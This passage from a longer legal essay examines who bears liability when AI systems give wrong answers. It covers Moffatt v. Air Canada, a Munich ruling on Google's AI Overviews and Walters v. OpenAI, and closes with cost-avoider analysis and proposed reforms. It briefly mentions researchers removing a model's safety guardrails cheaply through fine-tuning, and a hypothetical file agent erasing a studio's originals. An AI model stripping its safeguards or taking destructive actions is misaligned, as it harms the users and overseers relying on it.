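A company can argue that users should have checked an answer even without an enforceable clause requiring them to. It may claim that a person who relied on the answer was careless, or that no sensible reader would have believed it. A Canadian tribunal and a German court have rejected versions of this argument, but an American judge accepted one.

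### A correct rule one click away

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver. The site's chatbot said that bereaved passengers could get a reduced fare, and that those who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's date. Moffatt paid full fare both ways and then applied. Air Canada refused because its policy excluded applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked the words "bereavement fares" to a page that stated the rule correctly.

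*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, treated a chatbot's wrong answer as negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving people false information that they reasonably rely on and lose money by. The airline denied that it was liable for what its agents, including a chatbot, told customers. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the right rule on another page of the site. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why that page was "inherently more trustworthy" than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its site against another.

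Moffatt could have met this condition, since checking took one click. Rivers still ruled for Moffatt because a customer had no reason to suspect that one part of the site was wrong.

He awarded C$650.88, the difference between the fares Moffatt paid and the bereavement fares, which came to C$812.02 with interest and fees. (The two fares listed in the decision add up to $10 more than the total Rivers used, so Moffatt probably should have received a little more.)

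No court has to follow *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024 BCCRT 149. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented Air Canada, and Rivers decided the case without an oral hearing. In a message to other legal academics, Hedley (2024) called the decision low-level and its analysis superficial. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and the conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The airline also relied on its contract terms but never produced them, so Rivers held that it had not proved a contractual defence, and the case offers no guidance on a clause that tells customers to check a chatbot's answers.

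### Google's summary of a publisher

In January 2026, when people typed the name of a Munich publisher's online shop into Google, the search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". Anyone who accepted the suggestion saw an AI Overview, a summary that Google's AI writes above the ordinary search results. The summary opened with "yes", described the publisher as known for dubious business practices, listed the features of the supposed scam, and advised readers not to pay unjustified demands. Google's system had mixed up the publisher with other companies. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning about one of those companies, and that warning did not mention the publisher.

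The publisher and a related company complained on February 2 by letter and email, then through Google's online form. Eight days later a search still produced much the same text. They asked for an interim injunction, and on May 28 LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, granted most of what they requested.

Google argued that the links showed users where the information came from. Its lawyers added at the hearing that users could check those links and knew they should not trust AI blindly. The judges accepted that users might be able to check, but held that people who make a false statement are normally liable for it even if further research would disprove it. German courts already apply this rule to newspapers. Because many people read only the front page, a newspaper is liable for a front-page statement that makes complete sense by itself, whatever the article inside adds.

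The Overview also made complete sense on its own and gave no sign that it might be unreliable, so users had no reason to check it. The judges added that the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it if people had to open every link. The office worker had the same problem, because her checks took longer than the time the chatbot saved her.

The court also found that Google itself could compare an Overview with the pages behind it, automatically if necessary, and had not done so even after the complaints. If the law held Google liable only for obvious errors, the publishers might have had nobody to sue, because the websites Google drew on had not made the disputed statements.

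Checking everything in advance would be a much larger task. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), a security expert's comment on the ruling, estimates that Google makes 16,000 errors a second, based on five trillion searches a year and a 10% error rate. This is too high because it assumes that every search produces an Overview. The Munich court did not require Google to check everything. It suggested that a duty to examine a particular text might begin only when someone complains about it, and these publishers had complained.

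The ruling orders Google not to repeat the statements, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation, but does not award the publishers any money. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google plans to appeal. No appeal decision appears to have been issued by early December 2026.

### The journalist who did check

In 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group whose board he sat on. ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link he had given it. After more questions, it produced the false claim that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling the foundation's money. According to the ABA Journal, Riehl established within about an hour and a half that this was untrue, and he never published it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

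Judge Tracie Cason of the Gwinnett County Superior Court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI on May 19, 2025, without a trial. *Defamation in the AI Age*, an account by the law firm Haynes Boone, lists three independent reasons for the ruling, any one of which would have been enough for OpenAI to win.

The first reason was that the answer did not communicate a fact about Walters. Cason asked how a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have understood it. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes invented things, and he had seen repeated warnings about this. He also knew that its training data ended before the lawsuit began. She held that a reader who knew all that would not have believed the claim "without attempting to verify it". OpenAI's expert added that the output contained contradictions and other signs that it was not factual.

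The second reason was that Walters could not show fault. He gave no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. He argued instead that releasing ChatGPT was careless in itself, because OpenAI knew it made things up. Cason replied that such a rule would make OpenAI liable for every error, no matter how careful it was. As a public figure, Walters also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was false. His lawyers did not rebut the expert's evidence that OpenAI led the industry in trying to prevent errors.

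Finally, Walters admitted that he had lost nothing. He could not recover punitive damages either, because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

OpenAI argued in a 2023 brief that Riehl misused ChatGPT and broke its terms of use, but none of Cason's three reasons depended on a breach. She treated the warnings as evidence of what a reader would believe, not as a contract that bound Walters.

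AEI (2025), an article from a conservative American think tank, praises the ruling for encouraging providers both to warn users and to reduce errors. Cason's second reason encourages providers to reduce errors, because one that made no effort to prevent them could be negligent. Her first reason might not, since a provider that warned its users clearly could win however careless it had been. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, notes that if such disclaimers are enough to defeat liability, lawsuits of this kind have no future, but he thinks Walters's case was too weak to settle much.

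### Why OpenAI won and the others lost

| | Moffatt | Munich publishers | Walters |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the answer looked | Specific, on the airline's own site | Began with "yes" and gave advice | Contradictory, after ChatGPT failed to open the link |
| Warning when reading | None mentioned in the decision | None in the text | Repeated |
| What the reader believed | Believed it and bought tickets | The court asked only how an average user would read it | Doubted it and disproved it the same day |
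| Legal claim | Negligent misrepresentation | Injunction against false statements | Defamation damages |
| Must the company be at fault? | Yes | No | Yes |

The type of legal claim probably mattered as much as the warnings. Walters failed to prove fault or loss, but in Munich he, like the publishers, would not have needed to prove either to get an injunction. He might still have lost there on the remaining question of how an average user would have read the answer, but the court would not have focused on Riehl's unusual knowledge.

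The readers in all three cases were able to check. Moffatt could have followed the link, a Google user could have noticed that the cited article was about somebody else, and Riehl did check. Air Canada and Google lost because they had given their readers no reason to look further. A person who cannot evaluate an answer has a stronger excuse than Moffatt had, but if she saw a warning, the company will compare her with Riehl.

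The case of Scott Winters, the man with the blood clots, falls somewhere between Moffatt's and Riehl's. He believed what he read, as Moffatt did, and OpenAI gave him some warnings, as it gave Riehl. But his lawyers say the warnings became rarer and that ChatGPT's last answer reassured him. Riehl's conversation, by contrast, contained clues that something was wrong.

### People who never accepted the terms

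Moffatt was using the service that gave the wrong answer, but Walters and the publishers were outsiders whom the AI described falsely to other people. An outsider has not agreed to check anything, accept any risk or limit her damages, so the terms cannot waive her claim. If she has her own account, the provider may try to use those terms against her, as xAI did with Ashley St. Clair.

Suppose a chatbot falsely tells 1,000 people looking for a plumber that a local one has convictions for theft. A notice below each answer warns that AI can make mistakes. Because of the notice, 900 people ignore the accusation or look it up, but 100 believe it and hire someone else. The notice helps the plumber, who would otherwise lose more work. But if a court follows Cason's first reason and decides that a reasonable reader would have checked, he may recover nothing for the 100 customers he lost.

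The plumber is worse placed than any user because he cannot decline the product or check answers he never sees. The experiments on disclaimers suggest that many readers do not check, so the reasonable reader the law assumes may be more careful than the people who lost him the work. To account for this, a court could ask for evidence of how ordinary users react to the notice, which the provider may already have.

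An outsider who does find out about a wrong answer can complain to the provider. A general warning that some answers are wrong then becomes a weaker excuse, because the provider knows of a particular wrong answer and can do something about it.

People whom an AI agent physically injures, or whose records it deletes, may never have read any of its answers, so a disclaimer would not have changed what they believed. The provider can still argue that its warnings make the user more to blame. In the Florida Autopilot case, the driver's share of the blame reduced what the victims could collect from Tesla, even though the victims had accepted no terms. If someone who never accepted the terms wins against the provider, an indemnity may let the provider pass the cost to the user.

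### Rulings since the Munich decision

Four days after the Munich judgment, a regional court in Berlin ruled for Google in a case about the same feature. A company complained that AI Overviews mentioned its branded perfumes while pointing people to cheaper "scent twins" and linking to the sellers. According to *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), a comparison of the two cases by the law firm SKW Schwarz, the court held that Google was not using the trademarks in its own advertising. The court reasoned that a reasonably observant user would see the text as presenting information from other websites, and that every statement linked to a search result.

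Another law firm, Grünecker, prefers the Berlin approach in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026). It warns that making providers answerable for every generated response could lead them to restrict too much. SKW Schwarz thinks the two rulings may be compatible, because the AI text in the Berlin case stayed close to its sources and the text in the Munich case went beyond them. That seems right, and the legal questions differed too. The Berlin court considered what users understand to decide whose advertising they were reading, not who should catch a false accusation.

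In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, an American case still in progress, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's AI produced 22 false statements about him between August and October 2025, including accusations of sexual assault and claims that he had a criminal record. Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that its warnings meant no reasonable person could rely on the answers. Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court denied the request on July 24, 2026.

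Adams had no evidence of what Google's warnings said, how prominent they were or whether the people who asked about Starbuck saw them, so she left the question of their effect for later. She noted that Cason had ruled on Walters's claim only after both sides had gathered evidence. Delaware law also does not require proof that anyone believed a statement, only that someone would understand it as defamatory. Starbuck says that he complained to Google's legal department before any of the 22 statements appeared. Adams pointed out that Google had cited no case on how a disclaimer affects a claim that a company made false statements on purpose.

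The ruling does not show that Starbuck will win, because his allegations only had to be possible at this stage. His figure of 2,843,917 recipients came from Google's chatbot, and Google objected that he was relying on a system he accused of constantly lying about him. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that he had earlier sued Meta over its chatbot and dropped the case, which therefore set no precedent.

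In Ontario, the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google because an AI summary falsely identified him as a sex offender. His case could let a Canadian court consider whether a warning telling readers to check is a defence, an argument Air Canada never properly raised. No appeals court in any of the three countries appears to have ruled on that defence for an AI system.

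## When is it right for users to carry the risk?

Providers have a serious case for leaving much of the risk with users. Someone who asks ChatGPT how much weight a shelf can hold knows what will go on it and whether it will hang over a child's bed, and OpenAI usually doesn't. Hundreds of millions of people use the same system, for purposes as different as writing poems and asking about drugs, and no company could foresee all their uses. If OpenAI had to pay for every error, it would probably charge more or stop answering the questions that lead to claims, and people who cannot afford a professional would lose the most.

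Adults also often accept known risks. Cato Institute's *Products Liability* described the traditional American rule in 1977 as one under which someone who chose to face a known danger bore the loss alone. A person who knows that chatbots make mistakes, and uses one because it is quick and cheap, has arguably made that choice.

The case for users carrying the risk is strongest when they do wrong on purpose. Cato Institute's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users' Securities Violations* argues that liability should fall on the party who can prevent a violation at the lowest cost, which is unlikely to be the company that supplied the tool. *Principles for product liability with application to AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that users can choose not to misuse a product with almost no effort, while a designer who tries to stop them faces opponents who adapt. The same post reaches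 the opposite conclusion about honest mistakes, because a company can change a design once and spare every user the effort of constant care, which adds up to a great deal across millions of uses.

### The cheapest cost avoider

Guido Calabresi, a Yale law professor, did the most to develop the idea behind both arguments. He called the party who can avoid a loss most cheaply the "cheapest cost avoider". If the law makes that party bear the loss, the party has a reason to prevent the accident whenever prevention costs less than the harm.

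Ordinary rules about carelessness can leave the risk with the person who would have to spend more to prevent the accident. Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972) give an example in *Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva*, the Spanish version of a Yale Law Journal article. An accident would cost $100, and either the injurer could prevent it for $5 or the victim could prevent it for $50. Under the old rule that a careless victim recovers nothing, the injurer can skip the $5 precaution, because the victim will either spend $50 or lose her case. If she spends the $50, nobody gets hurt, but prevention costs $45 more than necessary.

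AI terms can have the same effect. If the figures were a thousand times larger, the harm would be $100,000, and preventing it would cost the provider $5,000 or the user $50,000. If a court treated a user condition as a complete defence, the provider could save its $5,000 and leave prevention to the user. A $100 cap on damages would be worse, because the provider would owe only $100 even if the user had done everything the terms required.

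Calabresi and Hirschoff would have a court ask which party was better placed to judge whether preventing the accident was worth the cost, and to act on that judgment. The court would not make the judgment itself. The ability to act matters because judging a risk is of little use to someone who can do nothing about it.

They apply this test to warnings by imagining a product that causes one user in a million to lose a leg. Printing the odds on the label helps a buyer choose only if she has some reason to think she is the one at risk and can buy something similar instead. The manufacturer can look for a safer product or develop a test that identifies the people in danger. If it sells an accurate test with the product, the buyer may become better placed to decide, especially if the product is a cosmetic with many substitutes. If the product is the only medicine that can save her life, the manufacturer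 probably remains better placed, because she has no alternative.

The notice "AI can make mistakes" is like that label without the odds. A provider that marked the answers most likely to be wrong would give users something closer to the test, and could fairly expect more of them.

A careless person isn't always the one who should pay. An employer who knows that workers sometimes misuse a machine may be better able to choose one that is hard to misuse. Conversely, Calabresi and Hirschoff mention the baseball fan who sits where no net protects him. He may be the best judge of whether the seat is worth the occasional stray ball, even if the player who threw it was careless.

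Segal (2026), in *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead*, argues that the cheapest cost avoider principle fails for AI. The doctor, driver or loan officer who makes the last decision often looks like the cheapest cost avoider but has no real control over the risks built into the system. Segal would place liability on whoever can best observe and manage those risks across all users. This is a good objection to blaming whoever makes the last decision, but the title overstates it, because Calabresi and Hirschoff already required the responsible party to be able to act, and Segal builds on their work.

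### A programmer, a patient and an owner

A programmer asks an AI system for a function that adds up a customer's charges, and the function ignores refunds. She can run it in seconds and knows to try it with a refund. The system may not have the information about how her business handles refunds unless she provides it. If she uses the function without testing it, she should bear the loss.

The answer changes if she cannot program. Beginners missed most of the hidden mistakes in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, so a provider that advertises finished apps to people who have never written code can expect them to do about as badly. The provider can also make the system ask about refunds and test the app before handing it over.

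The patient asks a chatbot how much of a medicine to take, and it gives her a dose that is too high. She cannot judge whether the dose is right. She could call a pharmacist, which would take perhaps ten minutes and is well worth doing to avoid poisoning. But she would need a reason to doubt this particular answer, and the provider is far better placed than she is to know how often its chatbot gets doses wrong.

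The comparison also changes when costs are added up across all users. Suppose a million people ask about doses each year, and each call to a pharmacist takes $3 worth of time. Checking every answer then costs $3 million a year. If the provider can take its doses from an official reference for $500,000 a year, it can prevent most of the errors for a sixth of the price, so it should carry the loss from a wrong figure. However, only the patient knows about her kidney disease. If the system asks about it and she gives a false answer, she should carry the resulting loss.

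In the hardest case, the owner of a photography studio lets an agent edit and delete files in the folder that holds the studio's work. She asks it to remove duplicates, and it deletes the originals and keeps the small previews. Every deletion is within the permissions she gave. She knew which files were irreplaceable, and a backup would have cost her a few dollars a month. But the provider could have made the agent move files to a holding folder for 30 days instead of erasing them.

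The permissions don't settle who should bear the loss. A man who gives his cleaner a key has allowed her into every room, but he hasn't agreed to let her throw out the furniture. If the provider could have added the holding folder for everyone at a low cost, it was probably the cheapest avoider, since otherwise each owner has to arrange her own protection. But an owner should bear the loss if she switched off the holding folder to save space, or if the agent told her plainly that it was about to erase the only copies and she approved.

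She may still recover nothing under present law because her loss is financial. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes that courts extend negligence to financial losses when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. Deliberate theft by an agent would fit that description better than a careless deletion.

A court can also divide a loss. If the provider in the $100,000 example expected to pay 10% of it, or $10,000, it would still spend $5,000 on prevention. But many injured people never make a claim. If only one in four does, the provider expects to pay $2,500 and has no financial reason to spend the $5,000. A small share of the blame works as an incentive only when most injured people can enforce it.

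### Does competition keep terms fair?

The general economic defence of standard terms is that companies compete on contracts as well as prices. Suppose a damages cap saves a provider $2 a year per subscriber and costs the average subscriber $1 in losses she can't recover. Both are better off if the provider keeps the cap and takes $1.50 off the price. If the cap costs her $5 instead, a rival can drop it, charge $2 more and offer a better deal. On this view, the terms that survive are those customers would choose over a higher price.

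The defence depends on customers noticing the terms. Suppose a woman compares only the prices of two chatbots, one at $240 a year and the other at $242. She buys the first, although its cap makes it $3 more expensive for her overall, and the rival loses a customer despite offering her better terms. Reading the terms wouldn't be enough to fix this, because she would also have to estimate her chance of being hurt. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, adds that health insurers don't charge people more for using risky AI products, so users have little financial reason to demand safer ones.

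Almost every provider excludes warranties, but this doesn't show that competition has failed, because competing companies would also converge on terms that customers preferred. Comparing what different customers get is more revealing. During the 2023 debate over the EU's AI Act, some people argued that small firms with safety obligations would buy only from developers who gave them proper assurances. The Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023) tested this against the terms of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI. All five sold their services "as is", and none gave business customers an enforceable promise about accuracy.

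That November, OpenAI promised to cover copyright claims against its enterprise and API customers. This suggests that competition can improve terms for customers whose lawyers read them. But ordinary users got no such protection, and Newman and Sawicki think the favourable publicity encouraged those users to believe they were covered.

### Bans that providers seldom enforce

Providers use their terms to restrict how people use AI as well as to limit their own liability. Henderson and Lemley, in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that these restrictions may have little force. A company that releases a model for download probably has no copyright in the model's output or its weights, the numbers that determine how it works. Without copyright, it can't sue for infringement when somebody breaks its rules. A contract claim may fail too, partly because federal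 copyright law overrides some state claims about copying. A contract also binds only the people who accepted it, so if a user posts the model's answer online, a stranger who reuses it isn't bound by the terms.

In December 2024 Henderson and Lemley knew of no model maker that had gone to court to enforce its terms, though some had suspended accounts. OpenAI, for example, banned a developer who had built a chatbot imitating a presidential candidate. xAI has since sued Harwood, the man accused of using Grok to make illegal images. Henderson and Lemley also found that models answered requests for medical, legal and financial advice even though their makers' terms restricted such advice. They recommend that legislators decide which uses to prohibit and that companies rely more on technical safeguards.

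Their argument has only limited bearing on injured users, because it concerns what happens when a provider sues. When a user sues, the provider wants to use the terms as a defence, and copyright has nothing to do with whether a liability cap or waiver is valid. This defence is weakest when the provider presents a ban as its safety measure. If its model answered the forbidden question and the company never acted on violations, the ban prevented nothing. An injured person can cite the same facts as evidence that the provider left out safeguards that might have worked.

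Providers can answer that safeguards also fail. Henderson and Lemley cite researchers who removed a model's safety guardrails by spending less than a dollar on OpenAI's customisation service. The law can't require a company to stop everyone who sets out to remove its safeguards, but it can require more of the company when a patient asks a plain question and gets a plain answer.

### Blame when a court enforces the term

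A court may enforce a term because the user clicked to accept it, or because businesses need to be able to rely on contracts. In either case the company may have treated the user badly, so it may win in court and still be to blame for the harm.

Suppose a hotel puts up a sign telling guests to test its pool for bacteria before they swim. It knows that no guest carries a testing kit, and it could test the water itself for a few dollars a day. It invites people to swim anyway, and some fall ill. Most people would blame the hotel, even if a court held the guests to the sign. An AI provider looks much like the hotel if it encourages lay people to ask about their health but makes them responsible for finding errors in the answers.

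The comparison holds only if users really cannot comply. A hotel with a "no diving" sign also knows that a few guests will ignore it, but any of them could obey, so its knowledge alone doesn't make it responsible. Likewise, a provider isn't to blame just because it predicts that some people will skip a one-minute check. It is more responsible if its product wears down their attention, as Claude Code's repeated permission requests did before Anthropic changed the default.

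A provider's claim that it never knew this particular user couldn't check an answer is also a weak defense, because companies use statistics to plan for risk. The hotel does this too, without knowing which guest will fall ill.

The best reply is that warning people respects their choices. Guests who see a sign saying "We do not test this water" can decide for themselves whether to drink it. Someone with no doctor may reasonably prefer a chatbot that is wrong one time in ten to no advice at all, and it would be patronising to take it away from her. If the provider has told her how often it is wrong, and has made the improvements a reasonable company would make, she has fairly accepted the remaining risk.

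This reply is a much better defense of honest warnings than of duties to check. "You must test the water" gives a guest no information about whether the water is safe. A general notice about mistakes is somewhere in between, because it reveals a risk but not its size. Even a clear warning is a poor excuse when the danger is easy to remove. If a man digs a hole across a public path and could cover it in a minute, he should cover it rather than just warn people about it.

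A user also cannot accept risks for other people. The bookkeeper may risk her own records, but her clients haven't agreed to let an agent work on theirs. If she was careless, she is to blame, but the provider is no less to blame for releasing an unsafe agent. When a jury assigns percentages of fault, they have to add up to 100, but two people can each be fully to blame. The provider may then owe something other than money, such as fixing the defect, telling other users about it and helping to recover the records.

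### What the reforms would cost

Newman and Sawicki want legislators to void the most one-sided clauses. They doubt clearer consent forms would help, partly because an earlier experiment found that showing people an unenforceable term made them more likely to think it was enforceable. They also think voiding one type of clause achieves little. If a state banned class-action waivers, a provider could still cap damages, make users waive negligence claims and require them to sue in its home courts. A bill that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley introduced in July 2025 has this weakness because it would void only arbitration clauses and class-action waivers, and only for a new legal claim over misused data.

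Their stronger proposal is to penalise companies that keep using void clauses, particularly when they use several together. Since 1872, California has refused to enforce agreements that stop employees from joining competitors, yet employers kept putting them in contracts and workers kept obeying them. Some states now fine employers for each worker affected.

Penalties would cost the government little, but they could be unfair to a small developer who copied a standard form and didn't know that one clause was void in Texas. A published list of forbidden clauses would solve most of that problem. Providers would also pass some of the cost of extra claims on to subscribers. Even if a cap were void, the patient with the wrong dose would still have to prove a defect or carelessness, and the provider could still blame her for not checking.

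A second reform would require providers to give users what they need to meet each condition, or else drop the condition. This follows the test for handing over a safety duty, under which the receiver must know the danger, be able to act and be likely to do so. A provider that wanted owners to supervise an agent might have to supply a readable list of planned deletions and a way to undo them. A provider that wanted users to check medical answers might have to publish its error rates by subject. Most of the expense comes once, when the company builds the tool. But a tool can look helpful when it isn't, like the display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested, which did little to improve accuracy. A rule would therefore have to depend on whether a tool works rather than on what features it has.

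Insurance would deal with the errors that remain after everyone has taken reasonable care. Logue proposes a federal scheme modelled on workers' compensation, in which AI companies would pay for physical injuries without proof of fault and injured people would give up the right to sue. The cost would be part of the product's price. He would exclude financial and legal advice and leave it to ordinary liability with a heightened duty of care, because otherwise companies would have to compensate an AI adviser's clients whenever the market fell.

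Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that strict liability would make people pay twice for the same protection. A patient's health insurance may already cover most of her $300,000 hospital bill, and under strict liability the price of her chatbot subscription would have to cover it as well. If the rule didn't improve safety enough to justify the extra cost, it would hurt the people it was meant to help. Geistfeld leads the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, so his view may influence courts. Logue instead uses health insurance to argue for strict liability, since insured users have less reason to avoid dangerous products. Geistfeld's objection is weakest for people without insurance and for losses that health insurance doesn't cover, such as years of lost wages.

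Providers would most welcome a safe harbour, which protects a company from some claims if it meets certain requirements. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) describes one that would give companies immunity in return for outside audits and disclosure. According to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?*, some state proposals would protect companies that follow recognised risk-management practices. But a company can follow every recommended practice and still rely on a condition in its terms that users can't meet.

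A better safe harbour would reward providers for testing whether users can catch errors. Before relying on a user's duty to check, a provider would plant errors in realistic answers and measure how many ordinary users caught them. If most did, courts would presume the duty reasonable for that group and task. If few did, the provider would have to change the design within a fixed time to keep its protection. This would remove the incentive under present law to avoid such tests, since a company that measures its users' failures creates evidence against itself, while one that doesn't can plead ignorance.

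The largest companies could afford the testing. If each test used 1,000 people at $30 each, a provider that tested 20 conditions after each of six model updates a year would spend $3.6 million a year. A two-person developer could not afford that and would need to rely on tests published by the model's supplier. An independent body would have to choose the planted errors, because providers would choose easy ones. Full immunity for providers would go too far, because a patient in the minority that missed an error would get nothing. A presumption in the provider's favor would still leave her a claim if she could show that the provider knew of the particular danger.
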